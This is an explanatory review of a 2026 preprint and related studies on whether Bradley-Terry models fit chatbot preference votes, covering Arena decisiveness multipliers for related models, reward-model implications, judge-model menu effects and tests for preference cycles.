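A November 2026 preprint by Bakshi and colleagues tests whether votes between related chatbots are more lopsided than the chatbots' scores imply. They should be if similar options are easier to tell apart, as in Tversky and Russo's experiment with rectangles.

Before looking at any votes, the researchers used public names and model cards to sort pairs of chatbots by relationship. Some pairs were versions of one model, such as two releases of GPT-4. Others were different sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B, or different generations from the same lab. The researchers treated all remaining pairs as unrelated and gave them a decisiveness multiplier of 1. They then estimated the scores and the other multipliers together.

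The main data were 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of votes against Llama 3 8B, based on how each did against the same other chatbots. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes.

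A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. For each pair of chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two chatbots' results against shared opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, a line fitted to these values should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab.

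The table shows how the multipliers change under other treatments of the data.

| Data and treatment | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 log, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2024 log, ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024 log, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2024 log, new scores every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024 log, each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
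| 2025 release, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 2025 release, separate scores for 20 topics | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

Keeping or dropping ties changes the estimated multiplier most for votes between versions of the same chatbot. Voters declared a tie in 44% of these votes, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots. Votes between versions therefore seem to produce either a tie or a fairly decisive result.

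Timing is a less likely explanation. Arena often matches a new chatbot against its predecessor soon after launch, when the voters and the other chatbots may differ from those later on. But estimating new scores every week hardly changed the multipliers, and excluding each chatbot's first four weeks increased the multiplier for versions of the same chatbot. Unrelated chatbots that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

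The 2025 release contains 135,634 votes on 53 newer chatbots. Together, the multipliers estimated from it differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.008 after allowing for extra variation between votes), but the release is too small to show that each one does. With the main analysis's minimum of 50 decisive votes per pair, all three intervals reach or nearly reach 1. The estimates are consistent with those from 2024, so they weakly support the earlier result.

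MultiPref includes every pairing of chatbots about equally often, so it offers a check without Arena's uneven choice of opponents. The multiplier is 1.47 (0.83 to 2.37) for the one pair that are two sizes of the same model, and 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for pairs from the same lab. Both intervals include 1, so these results add little.

### What makes these votes decisive

Limited attention could push the multipliers below 1, but it explains the overall pattern poorly. Voters may still miss differences on some prompts.

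Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the answers were. In the 2025 release, each standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%. Once their model included wording, the family relationships between chatbots added almost no information. In a smaller set of 2024 votes, similarity in formatting predicted decisiveness best, and the family relationships still added information. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor in both releases.

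If this pattern also holds in RLHF data, a developer might be able to predict unusually decisive comparisons from the text alone. This would be useful because two answers from one language model often share their wording and layout. But related chatbots also tend to do well on the same prompts, so the similar text may not be the cause of the pattern.

A correction would be most useful if it improved predictions of votes on chatbots that don't exist yet. To test this, the researchers estimated the multipliers from the 2024 log and held them constant. They scored the 2025 chatbots using only votes between unrelated models, then predicted the votes between related ones. The average improvement in predicting the winner was 0.00014 nats per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017.

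This test is inconclusive because it had little chance of detecting a realistic improvement. The scores of related chatbots usually differed by about half a unit. A 10% error in that difference changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point and increases the log loss by about 0.0003 nats per vote, much less than the width of the interval.

### Why a reward model might not have the same problem

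Arena gives each chatbot one score across all prompts, while a reward model can score every response separately. Pooling prompts can produce a large multiplier even when the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt.

Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for stories. A and A′ are versions of one chatbot that is good at code but bad at stories. On code, A scores 2.25 and A′ scores 1.75. On stories, A scores −1.75 and A′ scores −2.25. An unrelated chatbot, C, always scores 0.

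| | Code | Stories | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 90.5% | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| A′ over C | 85.2% | 9.5% | 47.4% |
| A over A′ | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

Given the pooled results against C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats A′ 55.3% of the time. A actually wins 62.2% of the time, a multiplier of about 2.4. Yet a reward model with the scores above would predict every vote correctly. The same arithmetic applies if the two columns are groups of voters instead of kinds of prompt, but a reward model that doesn't know who is voting couldn't correct for differences between the groups.

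The topic check is some evidence against this explanation. Bakshi and colleagues divided the prompts into 20 topics and let each chatbot's score vary by topic, and the multipliers rose instead of shrinking. But each topic contains many prompts, and Arena's voters judge each prompt only once, so the votes can't be used to test whether the effect would remain if every prompt had its own scores.

Pooling can also hide violations. If voters prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A on some prompts, but have the opposite preferences on others, the pooled votes may show no cycle. Arena results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fails for individual responses.

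The mix of pairs also matters for RLHF. A multiplier shared by every pair does not harm the fit, but multipliers may differ in datasets that combine pairs sampled from one language model with comparisons between different models or between human and machine answers. If they do, the fitted reward will exaggerate some gaps and understate others.

### Summaries from the same language model

Bakshi and colleagues looked for this problem in OpenAI's summarization comparisons, which include the labels OpenAI used to train its reward models. Their statistical model gives each summary a quality that stays the same in every comparison on its post, so ordinary variation in a language model's output doesn't look like a larger multiplier. Comparisons between a human-written summary and a machine-written one are the reference and have a multiplier of 1.

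The multiplier for two summaries from the same language model, or policy, was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) in the full data, 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training data alone, and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation data alone. The combined estimate is oddly higher than both separate ones. The combined analysis also assumes that other quantities, such as how much each source's summaries vary in quality, are the same in both parts, so differences between the parts might have inflated the estimate.

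Two other findings count against reading 1.17 as a similarity effect. Among pairs of machine-written summaries, those with more similar meanings had lower multipliers, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Labelers were also less confident about same-policy pairs than the quality gaps implied by other comparisons would predict.

The method may not be accurate enough for an effect this small. It uses random draws to average over the unknown qualities of the summaries. Increasing the number of draws from 128 to 1,024 left the same-policy multiplier almost unchanged at 1.16, but raised the multiplier for pairs from different model families from 1.04 to 1.15. In a simulated dataset with a known multiplier of 1.30, the method estimated 1.40.

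Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right. It also isn't evidence that Bradley-Terry holds, because they estimated multipliers for only a few kinds of pair and could have missed other violations, such as cycles among summaries from unrelated sources.

### Adding a third answer

The same researchers tested independence of irrelevant alternatives using language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models chose between two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgements in total. Each set of three contained answer A, an outside answer, and a third answer from either a sibling of A's model or an unrelated model of similar strength, as in the menu experiment described earlier.

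With all prompts pooled, adding a sibling answer raised the log-odds of the outside answer over A by 0.10 on average (0.05 to 0.16). If the outside answer and A were equally popular without the sibling, the outside answer would get 52.5% of the choices between them with the sibling present. A complete red-bus effect, as in Debreu's example, would give it two thirds.

Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the shift to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), which suggests that much of the pooled effect comes from siblings doing well or badly on the same prompts. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still had a clear positive shift of 0.12 each. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero. A developer therefore can't assume that one judge will respond to a larger menu the way another does.

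PRISM has similar data from people. In its opening turns, 1,396 participants rated up to four answers on one screen. After subtracting each model's average, the correlation between ratings was 0.50 for answers from two versions of a model, 0.27 for two sizes of a model, 0.33 for other models from one lab, and 0.14 for unrelated models. One would expect this pattern if people's reactions to related answers were correlated.

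The effect on choices was much less clear. Having another version of the same model on screen shifted the log-odds by 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.39), and the estimates for other sizes of the same model and for other models from the same lab were close to zero. The shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). PRISM has only two pairs of versions, so the human evidence for a red-bus effect among chatbot answers comes largely from one pair of models.

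### Weaker evidence of cycles

Several other results don't test whether human raters violate Bradley-Terry, though they may look like evidence that they do. Some concern language-model judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites earlier reports that such judges produce cycles. A count of cycles means little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance.

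Position bias can also create cycles. In *Whose Gold?*, three language-model judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of MultiPref items when researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would form a cycle on one triple in four if the order of each pair were random, the same rate as choosing by coin flip.

Chawla and colleagues ran a better test on the preferences of seven open-weight language models. The models chose between pairs of items from four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities compared by population and 50 isotopes compared by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders under four wordings, and the models answered each version more than once. For each triple of items, the researchers calculated how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then compared the average shortfall with the average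 in data simulated from a statistical model that gives each item one score.

The simulations could use any increasing curve to turn scores into win rates, so a rejection rules out more than the logistic formula. The test rejected the one-score model in nearly every case. When the researchers held wording and order fixed, it rejected in every case with p < 0.01. (They use "random utility" to mean models with independent and identically distributed noise. Their results don't rule out models in which the noise is correlated.)

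A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between a ranking that put Denver 3rd among the 50 cities and one that put it 41st. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. A mixture of rankings can also make a pool of human raters look inconsistent, but here the mixing may happen within one language model.

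Mixtures of rankings don't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking in three of the four tasks. A single ranking with independent noise would satisfy strong transitivity, but the test rejected strong transitivity in those three tasks. The violations there may be statistically clear but too small to affect predictions much. These results come from language models' choices about jokes, cities and isotopes, not from human judgements of responses to a prompt.

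Apparent cycles can also come from a dataset built to contain them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs cycles from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The construction compares responses A and B on one quality, B and C on another, and C and A on a third. The combined comparisons form a cycle even when each quality ranks the three responses consistently.

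These cycles can test whether a new kind of preference model can represent intransitivity, but they don't show that any rater is intransitive. Raheja and Pochhi suggest that human cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, and the UltraFeedback construction imitates this behaviour. Finding out whether raters switch criteria like this, and often enough to matter, requires repeated human votes on the same responses.

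A comparison of two leaderboards is weaker still. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, give each chatbot two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and set the log-odds of chatbot $i$ over chatbot $j$ to

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

If every $v$ equals 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues found that the fitted values of $v$ were close to 1 in votes from their own leaderboard. The values were more spread out in Chatbot Arena's votes, which they read as a sign of possible cycles, but sampling noise would also spread the values. They base their reading on a plot and report no significance test, and the comparison favors their own platform.

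Even a genuine spread needn't mean that the majorities cycle. When every $v$ is positive, the formula equals

$$v_i v_j\left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right),$$

so the chatbot with the higher ratio $u/v$ always wins the majority. The product $v_i v_j$ then acts as a decisiveness multiplier. Such votes would violate the product rule but still produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

### How much the misfit matters

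The violations on Chatbot Arena hardly affect the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues compared the ordinary leaderboard for the 2024 log with one that corrects for related chatbots, and the rank correlation was 0.9999. The average chatbot moved by 2.2 points on the Elo scale, and none moved by more than 8, which changes the expected win rate in an even match by about one percentage point. No two versions or sizes of a model swapped places.

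That isn't surprising, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. A multiplier above 1 also widens the gap between two related chatbots without changing which one is ahead.

The odds between related chatbots are less accurate. On held-out votes from 2024, the predicted log-odds were about 9% too close to even, so a predicted win rate of 70% should have been about 71.6%. The average error is smaller than the 1.37 multiplier would produce because most of the related pairs are different generations from one lab, where the multiplier is only 1.12. The error is much larger for some pairs. Ordinary scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes.

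Models more flexible than Bradley-Terry haven't improved predictions much. The model in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) allows the random terms of any two chatbots to be correlated, so votes between them can be more one-sided than their scores alone would predict. In Bakshi and colleagues' held-out tests, this model and others that allow cycles improved predictions by at most 0.0002 nats per vote overall. They did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of chatbots that had no votes in the data used to fit the models.

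The correction based on family relationships did better, but its gain was still only about 0.001 nats per vote, or 0.1% of the ordinary model's loss. Nearly all of that gain came from predicting ties better. Ameli and colleagues also found that standard models of ties had errors of more than 10% on Arena votes. For predicting Arena results, ties seem to be a bigger problem than the product rule.

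A lab choosing between an old and a new version of a chatbot has more reason to worry, because Bradley-Terry predicts the odds worst for this kind of pair. The lab can avoid the problem by collecting direct votes between the two versions. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 decisive votes of this kind were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. When the new version faced only other chatbots, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were collected.

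These errors are small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters. *Whose Gold?* looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. This could reflect a difference between experts and crowdworkers, but noise might also explain it. If every rater had the same 82% chance of preferring the better response, and nobody declared a tie, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 9% of such comparisons.

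The size of any misfit for reward models remains unknown. If the doubtful multiplier of 1.17 were correct, a pair of same-policy responses that the model predicts will split 62–38 would split 64–36. A test on one triple, with near-even comparisons against an outside response, would need about 14,000 votes on each of its three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.
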